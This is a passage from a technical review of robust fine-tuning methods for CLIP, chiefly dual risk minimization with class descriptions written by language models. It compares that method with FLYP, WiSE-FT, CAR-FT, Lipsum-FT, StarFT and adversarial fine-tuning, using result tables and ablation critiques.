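In the main experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the first term with FLYP's contrastive loss. This makes DRM identical to FLYP when $\lambda=0$, so FLYP is the natural baseline. They wrote one description for each ImageNet and iWildCam class. Land uses are hard to describe in a sentence, so for FMoW they asked GPT-4 for six sentences per class and averaged the text vectors.

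After training, the same two encoders provide two classifiers, one for each set of texts. DRM mixes their probabilities:

$$\hat p^{\,\text{dual}}=\beta\,\hat p^{\,\text{df}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat p^{\,\text{cd}},\qquad \beta=\frac1{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=3$, the descriptions get three quarters of the weight. If the default prompts give cougar 90% and jaguar 10%, while the descriptions give them 40% and 60%, the mixture gives cougar $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.4=52.5\%$. The default prompts determine the prediction here, despite their smaller weight, because they are more confident. Since DRM averages probabilities instead of text vectors, a class no longer has a single weight vector.

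Dual risk minimization adds a modest amount of time and expense. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on ImageNet took about 58 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 48 for FLYP. The descriptions for all 1,000 classes cost under $10, and computing the soft labels took less than three minutes.

### Results against FLYP

The next table gives ID and OOD scores for ViT-B/16, separated by a slash. The ImageNet OOD score is the average over the five shifted sets. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives rare and common species equal weight. The FMoW OOD score is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst.

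| Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 58.7 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |
| DRM | 82.0 / 63.2 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 68.7 / 45.9 |
| FLYP with WiSE-FT | 82.9 / 63.2 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 68.9 / 42.0 |
| DRM with WiSE-FT | 82.4 / 64.0 | 55.3 / 41.4 | 68.7 / 46.1 |

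DRM improves OOD scores over FLYP by 3.0 points on ImageNet, 4.4 on iWildCam and 4.6 on FMoW. These gains are well outside the variation between training runs, since the 95% confidence intervals over five runs are at most ±1.2 points. On ImageNet and FMoW, effective robustness must have risen, because ID accuracy fell slightly or hardly changed.

The larger encoders show a similar pattern. The table gives their OOD scores.

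| Encoder and dataset | FLYP | DRM | FLYP with WiSE-FT | DRM with WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 73.4 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| ViT-L/14, iWildCam | 41.9 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 49.8 |
| ViT-L/14@336, ImageNet | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| ViT-L/14@336, iWildCam | 45.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 | 51.8 |

On FMoW, the best OOD score with ViT-L/14@336 rose from 50.7 to 53.1. The largest OOD gain was 7.3 points, on iWildCam with ViT-L/14, but the ID score also rose, from 56.0 to 61.8. Effective robustness increased only if standard models gain less than about 1.3 OOD points for each ID point. DRM may improve training on this dataset in general, as well as robustness. Li and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ lowered training accuracy and raised validation accuracy on iWildCam, a sign of less overfitting.

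They also trained ViT-B/16 on photographs from some countries and tested it on others. On Dollar Street-DA, OOD accuracy was 71.8% with FLYP and 73.9% with DRM, although ID accuracy fell by a point. On GeoYFCC-DA, it was 58.0% with FLYP and 62.5% with DRM.

Two details make these comparisons more convincing. DRM has a setting, $\lambda$, that FLYP lacks, but every value from 1 to 5 gave a higher OOD score than FLYP on both ImageNet and iWildCam. Li and colleagues also trained on ImageNet with batches of 256 images, whereas Goyal and colleagues used 512. This difference probably didn't favor DRM, because Goyal and colleagues found that halving the batch lowered FLYP's OOD accuracy by about a point.

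### Where the ImageNet gain comes from

The average hides large differences between the shifted sets. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/16.

| Method | -V2 | -R | -A | -Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 55.4 |
| FLYP | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 58.7 |
| DRM | 73.4 | 77.8 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| FLYP with WiSE-FT | 73.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 60.8 |
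| DRM with WiSE-FT | 73.9 | 79.5 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 59.7 |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for almost four fifths of DRM's gain over FLYP. They are also the two sets on which FLYP was less accurate than the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, DRM raises accuracy from FLYP's 71.4% to 77.8%, about the same as the zero-shot model's 77.7%.

The ObjectNet result fits poorly with the idea that DRM makes the model rely on the object. ObjectNet has random backgrounds, so a model that relies on the object should have a larger advantage there than on most sets. Yet DRM scores no higher than FLYP on ObjectNet, and 1.1 points lower when both use WiSE-FT. This is not decisive, because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation, which descriptions can't help with. But the pattern across the five sets looks more like DRM protecting CLIP's original abilities in general than specifically reducing the model's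 use of backgrounds.

WiSE-FT offers the same kind of protection without any text. FLYP with WiSE-FT averages 63.2% on the shifted sets, the same as DRM alone, and has 0.9 points higher ID accuracy. When FLYP and DRM both use WiSE-FT, DRM's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8. With the larger encoders, FLYP with WiSE-FT also comes within half a point of DRM alone on ImageNet.

The WiSE-FT baseline could have been stronger still. Li and colleagues, like Goyal and colleagues, chose the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ by ID validation accuracy, which favors weights close to the fine-tuned model. With standard fine-tuning, this gives 82.5% on ImageNet and an average of 61.9% on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) repeats scores from Wortsman and colleagues, who recommend $\alpha=0.5$. There, standard fine-tuning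 with WiSE-FT scores 81.7% on ImageNet, 0.8 points lower, but averages 64.4% on the same four sets. DRM alone scores 82.0% and averages 64.3%, and DRM with WiSE-FT scores 82.4% and averages 65.1%. DRM's advantage on ImageNet over this older method with a better choice of $\alpha$ is less than a point.

Averaging explains the gain less easily on iWildCam and FMoW, where DRM with WiSE-FT still leads FLYP with WiSE-FT by more than 4 points with ViT-B/16. But the choice of $\alpha$ may matter here too. For standard fine-tuning on iWildCam, the scores with and without WiSE-FT are identical, so selecting $\alpha$ by ID accuracy apparently led to no averaging. With a larger encoder and $\alpha=0.5$, Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points OOD on the same dataset. Plotting OOD against ID scores for every $\alpha$, as Goyal and colleagues did for FLYP, would make the comparison fairer.

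DRM seems not to have been independently replicated so far. Li and colleagues released their trained models with scores close to the published ones, such as 40.5 OOD on iWildCam with ViT-B/16, so others can check the evaluation but not the training. Later comparisons of fine-tuning methods provide little further evidence. *The Geometry of Robustness* includes FLYP and WiSE-FT but not DRM. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the original model's, also tests on iWildCam and FMoW, but its iWildCam scores are plain accuracy and can't be compared with DRM's F1 scores.

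### What the ablation separates

To find out which parts of DRM matter, Li and colleagues ran experiments with ViT-L/14 on iWildCam in which they removed or replaced one part at a time. The models in the last four rows of the table all use both sets of texts and mix two classifiers at test time, and they differ only in the targets for the second loss.

| Training | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts only (FLYP) | 56.0 | 41.9 |
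| Descriptions only, in FLYP's loss | 56.9 | 43.4 |
| Both, one-hot labels | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Both, soft labels from default prompts | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Both, soft labels from descriptions (DRM) | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| Both, soft labels from descriptions, no normalization | 32.1 | 24.2 |

The first two rows compare default prompts and descriptions in fine-tuning most directly, because nothing else changes. Descriptions raise the OOD score by 1.5 points and the ID score by 0.9. These gains are small and come from a single dataset. They may also be weak evidence that the meaning of the descriptions helps, since fine-tuning can teach the text encoder to treat any distinct text as a label.

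Using both texts with one-hot labels raises the OOD score to 45.1. This is 3.2 points above FLYP, or 44% of DRM's total gain. Some of this improvement probably comes from combining two classifiers that make different mistakes.

The soft labels from descriptions add the other 4.1 points. Soft labels alone can't explain this gain, because those from default prompts do no better OOD than one-hot labels. This is the best evidence in the study that the choice of text matters, but it calls for some caution because the row with soft labels from default prompts has exactly the same two scores as another variant, in which both losses use default prompts and the soft labels come from descriptions. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

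The raw predictions from descriptions are often wrong. Training on them without normalization lowers the OOD score to 24.2, far below FLYP, and descriptions without class names also classify poorly in zero-shot tests. The normalization removes differences between classes and uses the true labels, so the descriptions determine only how typical an image is of its class and which other classes it resembles.

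Other variants show how the gain divides between training and testing.

| Variant of DRM | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Only default prompts at test time | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| Only descriptions at test time | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| Two models with separate training, probabilities averaged | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| Second loss only, with default prompts | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Second loss only, with descriptions | 51.7 | 46.3 |

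A DRM model that uses only default prompts at test time still beats FLYP by 3.2 points OOD, so the training itself improves the encoders. Mixing the two classifiers adds another 4.1 points. Averaging two separate models, one trained on each loss, works less well than training one model on both, so ensembling alone does not explain DRM's gains.

The last two rows help separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the text. With only the second loss, default prompts do almost as well as descriptions (45.3 against 46.3), although the soft labels come from descriptions in both cases. The descriptions thus seem to help mainly through the soft labels they produce. A further experiment supports this. Li and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which has no text encoder, and gave it two new last layers, one for each loss. Soft labels from CLIP ViT-L/14 again raised its OOD score on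 iWildCam. But CLIP is a stronger model trained on far more varied data, so its predictions might help a ResNet-50 whatever prompts produced them.

DRM's OOD score also depends on the fine-tuning method it builds on. DRM scored 43.9 with standard fine-tuning and 46.3 with LP-FT, which are 2.0 and 4.4 points above FLYP alone. With FLYP as the starting method, DRM scored 7.3 points above FLYP alone.

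Li and colleagues tested changes to the text or the targets only on iWildCam, which differs from ImageNet in ways that could matter. CLIP recognizes few iWildCam classes well, the images come from fixed cameras, and the animals have distinctive markings that a sentence can describe. On ImageNet, they varied only $\lambda$, so there is no direct evidence about whether the text matters for the gain on ImageNet-R.

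### Descriptions from other language models

Li and colleagues also repeated the iWildCam experiment with descriptions from five language models.

| Source of descriptions | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLYP) | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 54.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 53.9 | 40.5 |

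The paper labels these results as ViT-L/14, but the scores for FLYP and GPT-4 are identical to its ViT-B/16 results, so the label is almost certainly wrong. Comparing this table with the ablation would be misleading, because the ablation's scores are for the larger encoder.

Larger models give slightly better results, but even the weakest descriptions beat FLYP by 3.1 points. This is useful in practice because the smallest Llama model can run on a single computer. That model wrongly described the white-lipped peccary, a dark, pig-like animal, as having "reddish-brown fur with a distinctive white stripe", and it also gave the waterbuck the wrong color. GPT-3.5 listed the "distinctive call" of a bird, the great tinamou, which no photograph can show. Despite such mistakes, these models' descriptions scored at most 1.3 points lower than GPT-4's. Either the correct parts of the descriptions are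 enough, or much of the gain doesn't depend on their being correct.

Language models are less reliable in specialized fields. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote inaccurate descriptions of eye diseases and breast tissue. They suggest asking experts to correct the text or showing example images to a model that can process them. They did not check every description in their own experiments.

### Missing controls

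The simplest missing test would be to give each species another species' description, then compute the soft labels and train as usual. The texts would still be fluent animal descriptions, but of the wrong animals. In zero-shot classification, this swap lowered accuracy below that of the default prompt. If DRM kept most of its gain after the swap, the meaning of the descriptions could not be the main cause of that gain.

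Replacing the second set of texts with random text would test whether their meaning matters. The closest existing result is for Lipsum-FT, which uses random text to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. In Li and colleagues' comparison with ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, Lipsum-FT scored 36.6 OOD and DRM scored 40.0. But Lipsum-FT doesn't use soft labels of this kind or mix two classifiers, so the difference could come from the method instead of the text.

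The most informative control would replace the descriptions with a second default template, such as "a picture of a cougar". This template would supply the texts for the second loss, the soft labels and the second classifier, and DRM would otherwise work as before. The existing test with soft labels from default prompts is less informative because it trains the description classifier to reproduce predictions that came from different texts. In DRM, the targets and the classifier share the same texts, so the second loss also keeps the model close to its original predictions, which Li and colleagues give as one reason why DRM works. A second template would preserve that effect, so comparing this control with DRM would show how much the descriptions add. FLYP gained nothing on ImageNet from using 80 templates instead of one, but that experiment varied the wording within a single classifier and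 used no soft labels.

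## Fine-tuning guided by random, contextual or misleading text

Li and colleagues never replaced DRM's descriptions with text that doesn't describe the classes' appearance. Three other fine-tuning methods use such text. CAR-FT uses phrases about an image's style and setting, Lipsum-FT uses random strings, and StarFT uses phrases that name misleading features. All three keep more OOD accuracy than standard fine-tuning. Where researchers compared random with meaningful text within one of these methods, random text did better or nearly as well.

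All three methods add a penalty to the usual classification loss. Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the list of an image's affinities with some texts $t_1,\dots,t_M$, computed with the current weights $\theta$. With $\theta_0$ as the original weights, the total loss over $N$ training images is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{class}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(a_{\theta_0}(x_i),\,a_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

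The first term trains the model to recognize the classes, and the second grows as the image's relation to the texts moves away from what it was before fine-tuning. The methods differ mainly in which texts and which distance $D$ they use.

The choice of texts determines which changes the penalty measures. If the text encoder is frozen and training moves an image's vector by $\Delta$, the affinity with text $t$ changes by $\langle\Delta,g(t)\rangle$. A move orthogonal to every text vector therefore incurs no penalty, and the model can use those directions to learn the new task.

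### Preserving predictions about context

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that CLIP loses its ability to recognize an image's style when it is fine-tuned. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, zero-shot CLIP identified the style correctly for 82.5% of images. After a few passes of fine-tuning on class labels, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

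Their method, CAR-FT, preserves this ability. For each template, such as "a sketch of a", it averages the text vectors over all class names, which leaves a vector for the context alone. A softmax over an image's affinities with these vectors gives context probabilities $p_\theta(c\mid x)$, and the penalty is the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities:

$$D=\sum_c p_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)}{p_\theta(c\mid x)}.$$

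A model fine-tuned this way recognized the style of 83.5% of PACS images. The next table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.2 | 48.7 |
| CAR-FT | 83.3 | 56.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 58.1 |
| CAR-FT with WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 58.9 |

These OOD averages are lower than those in other papers because Mao and colleagues' ObjectNet scores are much lower (29.8% for the zero-shot model, compared with 55.4% in Li and colleagues' tests). CAR-FT beats standard fine-tuning by 8.2 points OOD. Averaging old and new weights, which uses no extra text, gives a higher OOD score but a lower ID score.

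Mao and colleagues varied the templates but did not try meaningless ones. The 80 standard templates gave 56.9% OOD accuracy, seven found by a search gave the same, and seven picked at random gave 56.5%, so a few templates are evidently enough.

Their results on DomainBed, a group of five datasets where the model trains on some domains and is tested on another, give a little more evidence about the effect of prompt content. On PACS, the prompts named the actual styles, including the style of the test images, and accuracy rose from 93.7% to 96.8%. TerraIncognita, which has wildlife photographs from different camera locations, had no domain names, so the researchers used the ImageNet templates instead. Accuracy there rose from 52.3% to 61.9%, the largest gain of the five. PACS left less room for improvement, but the TerraIncognita result shows that naming the right context was not necessary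 for a large gain.

### Preserving affinities with random strings

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, dropped meaning altogether. At each training step, their method draws 80 strings of eight random tokens (words or word fragments) from CLIP's vocabulary. It then penalizes the squared change in the image's affinities with them:

$$D=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(A_\theta(x,t_m)-A_{\theta_0}(x,t_m)\big)^2 .$$

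The idea of guiding fine-tuning with random text came from measurements that did not fit the theory that fine-tuning mainly changes the features of images like those in the training set. Nam and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP moved the features of shifted images about as far as those of training-like images on ImageNet, and further on DomainNet. Drift in affinities with random text was a better guide to robustness. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with less of this drift kept more of their accuracy under shift.

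The paper also compares penalties that preserve other things. The table shows ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch.

| What the penalty preserves | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard fine-tuning) | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| The image vector itself, without text | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| Class predictions from default prompts | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| Context predictions (CAR-FT) | 83.2 | 59.4 |
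| Affinities with random strings (Lipsum-FT) | 83.3 | 62.7 |

The text-free penalty does as well as the two that use meaningful text, and using random strings adds another three points. Text therefore seems to help by determining which movements of the image vector are penalized, whatever the text says. A differently weighted penalty on the image vector might narrow the gap. Results were similar on DomainNet, where models trained on photographs and tested on paintings, clipart, infographics and sketches had an average OOD accuracy of 54.7% with standard fine-tuning, 56.7% with CAR-FT and 59.1% with Lipsum-FT.

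Lipsum-FT and CAR-FT use different distance measures and different text, so Nam and colleagues tested all four combinations. The table gives accuracy on two DomainNet styles and two shifted ImageNet sets.

| Text | Distance | Paintings | Infographics | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context templates | KL | 64.4 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 43.7 |
| Context templates | Squared | 65.7 | 44.5 | 74.4 | 49.2 |
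| Random strings | KL | 66.0 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 48.4 |
| Random strings | Squared | 66.3 | 46.0 | 75.9 | 49.9 |

Random strings beat context templates in every column, by 1.6 to 4.7 points with the KL distance but only 0.6 to 1.5 with the squared distance. The squared distance is stricter because it also penalizes a change shared by all the texts, which leaves the softmax probabilities used in the KL distance unchanged. If an image's scores with two texts fall from 27 and 25 to 24 and 22, the KL penalty is zero, while the squared penalty is 4.5.

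Fine-tuning with random strings gives the clearest evidence in the fine-tuning literature that the text need not mean anything. The strings' advantage over the context templates could come from variety rather than meaninglessness, since the strings change at every step and the templates stay fixed. Fresh, meaningful captions at each step might do just as well. String length had a small effect on ImageNet-R, where accuracy was 74.9% with one token per string, 75.8% with eight and 74.6% with 32. Drawing 10 strings per step worked about as well as drawing 320.

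Fine-tuning guided by random text (Lipsum-FT) also helped CLIP retain its ability to recognize classes left out of fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 150 bird species and tested it on 50 others, with all 200 as possible answers. Accuracy on those 50 species fell from 52.5% to 33.6% with standard fine-tuning, 44.6% with CAR-FT and 48.5% with Lipsum-FT.

As with DRM, weight averaging is a strong competitor on ImageNet. A mixture of 70% fine-tuned and 30% original weights scored 82.8% ID and 62.2% OOD, half a point below Lipsum-FT on both. Lipsum-FT lengthened training by about 20% because each step also runs the original model. The two methods combine well. Lipsum-FT with a 20% share of original weights scored 82.6% ID and 63.7% OOD.

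### Naming misleading features

In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) chose text describing features that a model should not learn to rely on. They prompted a language model to list possible spurious correlations in image classification, and it produced "background", "texture" and "resolution". It then generated phrases for each, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach".

StarFT builds on FLYP, which trains both encoders with default prompts as captions. For the penalty, it adds a random background phrase to every caption in the batch. With $S_j$ as the altered caption of image $j$ and $y_j$ as its class, it computes how image $x_i$ divides its probability among the captions of other classes:

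$$q_\theta(j\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{A_\theta(x_i,S_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_i}e^{A_\theta(x_i,S_k)/\tau}},\qquad y_j\neq y_i .$$

The penalty is the KL divergence between the original model's $q$ and the fine-tuned model's. Suppose an image shows a husky in front of mountains, and the batch contains the captions "a photo of a beagle on the beach" and "a photo of a tabby in the mountains". If fine-tuning makes the model give more weight to mountains, probability moves toward the tabby caption and the penalty rises. The penalty holds such associations at their original strength, so it does not remove those that CLIP already had.

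With ViT-B/16, StarFT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% on the same four shifted sets, compared with 82.6% and 60.6% for FLYP. With ViT-L/14, it scored 86.4% and 76.1%, compared with 86.2% and 72.8%. DRM, which uses careful descriptions of every class, scored 82.0% and 64.3% with ViT-B/16. So on ImageNet, a short list of background phrases protects OOD accuracy as well as a thousand class descriptions do, with a smaller loss of ID accuracy.

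The ablation separates the penalty from the content of the added phrase.

| Captions in the penalty | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (FLYP) | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| Default prompts | 80.4 | 63.2 |
| Default prompts plus random tokens | 82.3 | 63.8 |
| Default prompts plus background phrases | 82.7 | 64.2 |

Default prompts alone produce 2.6 points of the 3.6-point OOD gain, but they lower the ID score by 2.2 points. Random tokens recover most of that loss, perhaps because the penalty no longer applies to the exact captions the model has to relearn. Real background phrases add only 0.4 points to each score, and the table has no standard errors. Phrases about texture or resolution, such as "smooth" or "blurred", work slightly better OOD than background phrases, at 64.7%. If StarFT helped mainly by stopping the model from relying on backgrounds, one would expect background phrases to do clearly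 better than the others.

The evidence that the phrases' meaning matters is stronger on Waterbirds, a dataset built with misleading backgrounds. The fine-tuned models were trained only on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP, 21.5% for FLYP, 24.8% for CAR-FT and 40.2% for StarFT, which also had the highest average accuracy. StarFT's large improvement is somewhat surprising, because a penalty that preserves old associations shouldn't make the model less biased than the original. Kim and colleagues ran the random-token control only on ImageNet and its shifted versions, so the gain on Waterbirds could still come from something other than the phrases' meaning.

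On the two WILDS datasets, StarFT barely helped. Kim and colleagues report OOD scores of 37.1 on iWildCam and 41.0 on FMoW, compared with 36.6 and 40.1 for FLYP in the same tests. On iWildCam, leaving the true class in the penalty lowered the score to 35.0. CLIP recognizes few of the species in that dataset, so preserving its predictions about them hurts performance.

### Descriptions against random text

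Li and colleagues compared DRM with Lipsum-FT on FMoW as well as iWildCam. The table shows OOD scores for ViT-B/16.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| Lipsum-FT | 36.6 | 41.3 |
| DRM | 40.0 | 45.9 |

DRM leads Lipsum-FT by 3.4 and 4.6 points, but the methods differ in more than their text, soft labels and number of classifiers. Lipsum-FT adds its penalty to standard fine-tuning and freezes the text encoder, while DRM builds on FLYP and trains both encoders.

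These differences are large enough to matter. In DRM's ablation on iWildCam, which used a larger encoder than the comparison with Lipsum-FT, dropping the second classifier at test time lowered performance by more than DRM's lead over Lipsum-FT on that dataset. So did building on standard fine-tuning instead of FLYP.

A fair test would change only the text, for example by replacing the random strings in Lipsum-FT's penalty with class descriptions. Without such a test, the table shows that DRM is the better method on these datasets, but not whether descriptions are the reason. Lipsum-FT and StarFT also penalize drift from the original model, and neither comes close to DRM there, which weakens the idea that any such penalty would give the same gains.

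### Varying the images instead of the text

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* gets similar protection on ImageNet without adding any text. It makes a randomly altered copy $\tilde x_i$ of each training image, for example by rotating or recoloring it, and penalizes two kinds of change in the model's class scores $f_\theta$:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_{\theta_0}(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

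The first term keeps the scores on altered images close to the original model's. The second encourages the same prediction on an image and its altered copy. The paper calls this function-space regularization because it constrains the model's outputs rather than its weights. The only text used is apparently the ordinary class-name prompts that produce the original classifier's class weights.

The paper also re-ran the text-based methods. The table gives ID accuracy and the average on the four shifted sets, separated by a slash.

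| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.27 / 54.10 | 85.26 / 67.44 |
| CAR-FT | 82.66 / 59.26 | 85.77 / 71.92 |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.39 / 54.62 | 86.10 / 72.68 |
| Function-space regularization | 83.28 / 63.04 | 86.77 / 74.25 |

Function-space regularization scores best with both encoders. In the comparison by Nam and colleagues, preserving class predictions on the unaltered training images improved out-of-distribution performance by only 2.5 points. The altered images may therefore serve the same purpose as the varied text in Lipsum-FT, which is to test the model on more than the training set.

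The re-run also casts some doubt on Lipsum-FT. With ViT-B/16, Lipsum-FT gained half a point OOD over standard fine-tuning, whereas Nam and colleagues found a gain of 5.6 points. The re-run used a peak learning rate three times as high, which may partly explain the difference, but Lipsum-FT gained a normal 5.2 points with ViT-L/14.

On iWildCam, the paper reports F1 scores as well as accuracy. With ViT-B/16, function-space regularization reached an OOD F1 of 39.3 and Lipsum-FT reached 36.9. These scores can't be used to rank the two methods against DRM, which scored 40.0, because the experiments differ too much. Standard fine-tuning scored 22.3 in the paper's tests but 35.0 in Li and colleagues' comparison.

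### Descriptions and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small to see, that an attacker computes to cause a mistake. Unlike a new camera location or a drawing style, it targets one particular model. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify images correctly despite perturbations added during training. For CLIP, the attack usually lowers the image's similarity to a single default prompt.

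Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that such attacks are specific to the prompt. On six ImageNet animal classes, every attacked image lost affinity with the default prompt, but only 64.8% lost affinity with CuPL's descriptions of the class. They conclude that these attacks may fail to fool CLIP when it uses descriptions. However, they measured only affinity with the correct class, and an attack can also succeed by raising the image's affinity with another class.

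Their method, SAFT, attacks and trains against $K=5$ descriptions at once. In its basic form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_\theta(x+\delta,t_{y,k})\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, here 1/255 of the full range. Because average affinity equals affinity with the mean text vector, the attack still has a single target per class. The descriptions only move that target.

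In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the loss from an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, but replaced its template with descriptions. They trained the ViT-B/32 image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and tested it there and on 15 other datasets. The table shows accuracy on clean images, then under a standard 100-step attack.

| Training | Tiny-ImageNet | 15 other datasets |
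|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 79.04 / 13.55 | 52.72 / 6.62 |
| TGA-ZSR, one template | 76.84 / 47.87 | 54.58 / 31.50 |
| SAFT, CuPL descriptions | 73.47 / 53.27 | 55.27 / 35.35 |
| SAFT, descriptions written from sample images | 74.88 / 50.79 | 56.01 / 33.78 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, CuPL's descriptions raised accuracy under attack by 5.4 points compared with the template but lowered clean accuracy by 3.4. On the other datasets, they raised accuracy under attack by 3.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.7. The improvement was smaller under AutoAttack, a more demanding combination of attacks, where average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 28.9% to 30.1%.

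SAFT keeps the five descriptions of each class that are closest to the class name according to CLIP's text encoder, a filter Zhang and colleagues intended to remove false statements. Without the filter, average accuracy under attack on the other datasets was 33.6%, so the filter accounts for 1.7 of the 3.9 points gained. But closeness to the class name is a poor test of whether a description is true, and the filter may help simply by keeping the target near that name. The descriptions written from sample images, which should be more accurate and distinctive, gave less protection than CuPL's. Training against five ordinary templates, or against the class name with random words, would show how much of SAFT's gain comes from having several texts and how much from what they describe.

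## Learning small classifiers and prompts from descriptions

The fine-tuning methods covered so far retrain the image encoder, and some also retrain the text encoder. With only a few labeled images per class, it takes less compute to freeze CLIP's weights and learn a small component on top. Some methods use descriptions as input features for this component. Others use descriptions as fixed references that keep learned prompts from drifting.

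Most of these studies follow a protocol used in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021). They train on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labeled images per class and test on the full test set, averaging over three runs. To measure robustness, researchers usually train on 16 images of each ImageNet class, 16,000 in all, then test on the shifted sets without further training. The zero-shot classifier is an important baseline here because training on a few photographs can easily make CLIP worse at recognizing drawings.

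### Choosing among thousands of affinities

SLR-AVD (sparse logistic regression using augmented visual descriptors) turns descriptions into features. Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023), in *Text Descriptions Are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning*, asked GPT-3 for a long list of descriptions of each class and attached each one to the class name, as in "cats which has pink tongue". For each class, they also included the average vector of seven templates. This gave 6,804 text vectors for ImageNet. An image's features are its affinities with all of them, $h_j(x)=\langle f(x),g_j\rangle$, where $g_j$ is text vector $j$. A classifier with weights $w_{y,j}$ gives class $y$ the score $\sum_j w_{y,j}h_j(x)$, and training on $N$ images minimizes

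$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat p_w(y_i\mid x_i)+\mu\sum_{y,j}|w_{y,j}| .$$

The second term, with strength $\mu$, pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each class keeps only some of the texts. A class may also use texts written for other classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the most heavily weighted texts included "frogs which has large, bulging eyes" but also "horses which has intelligence".

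SLR-AVD gives each class a single weight vector, $\sum_j w_{y,j}\,g_j$, as do averaged prompts and linear classifiers trained directly on image vectors. With ViT-B/16, these vectors have 512 dimensions, and 6,804 varied texts very likely span all of them, so SLR-AVD can represent the same classifiers as direct training on image vectors. The two methods differ in that SLR-AVD favors classifiers built from a few text vectors. This is sensible when labels are scarce, because those vectors already point roughly toward images of their classes.

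The table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average on five shifted sets (ImageNet-V2, -R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet).

| Classifier | Images per class | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, seven templates | 0 | 68.78 | 58.66 |
| Zero-shot, templates and descriptors | 0 | 69.53 | 59.03 |
| Linear, on image vectors | 16 | 67.55 | 46.72 |
| SLR-AVD | 16 | 71.40 | 53.79 |
| Linear, on image vectors | 32 | 71.15 | 49.41 |
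| SLR-AVD | 32 | 73.67 | 56.35 |
| Linear, averaged with zero-shot weights | 16 | 71.40 | 59.20 |
| SLR-AVD, averaged with zero-shot weights | 16 | 72.23 | 59.55 |

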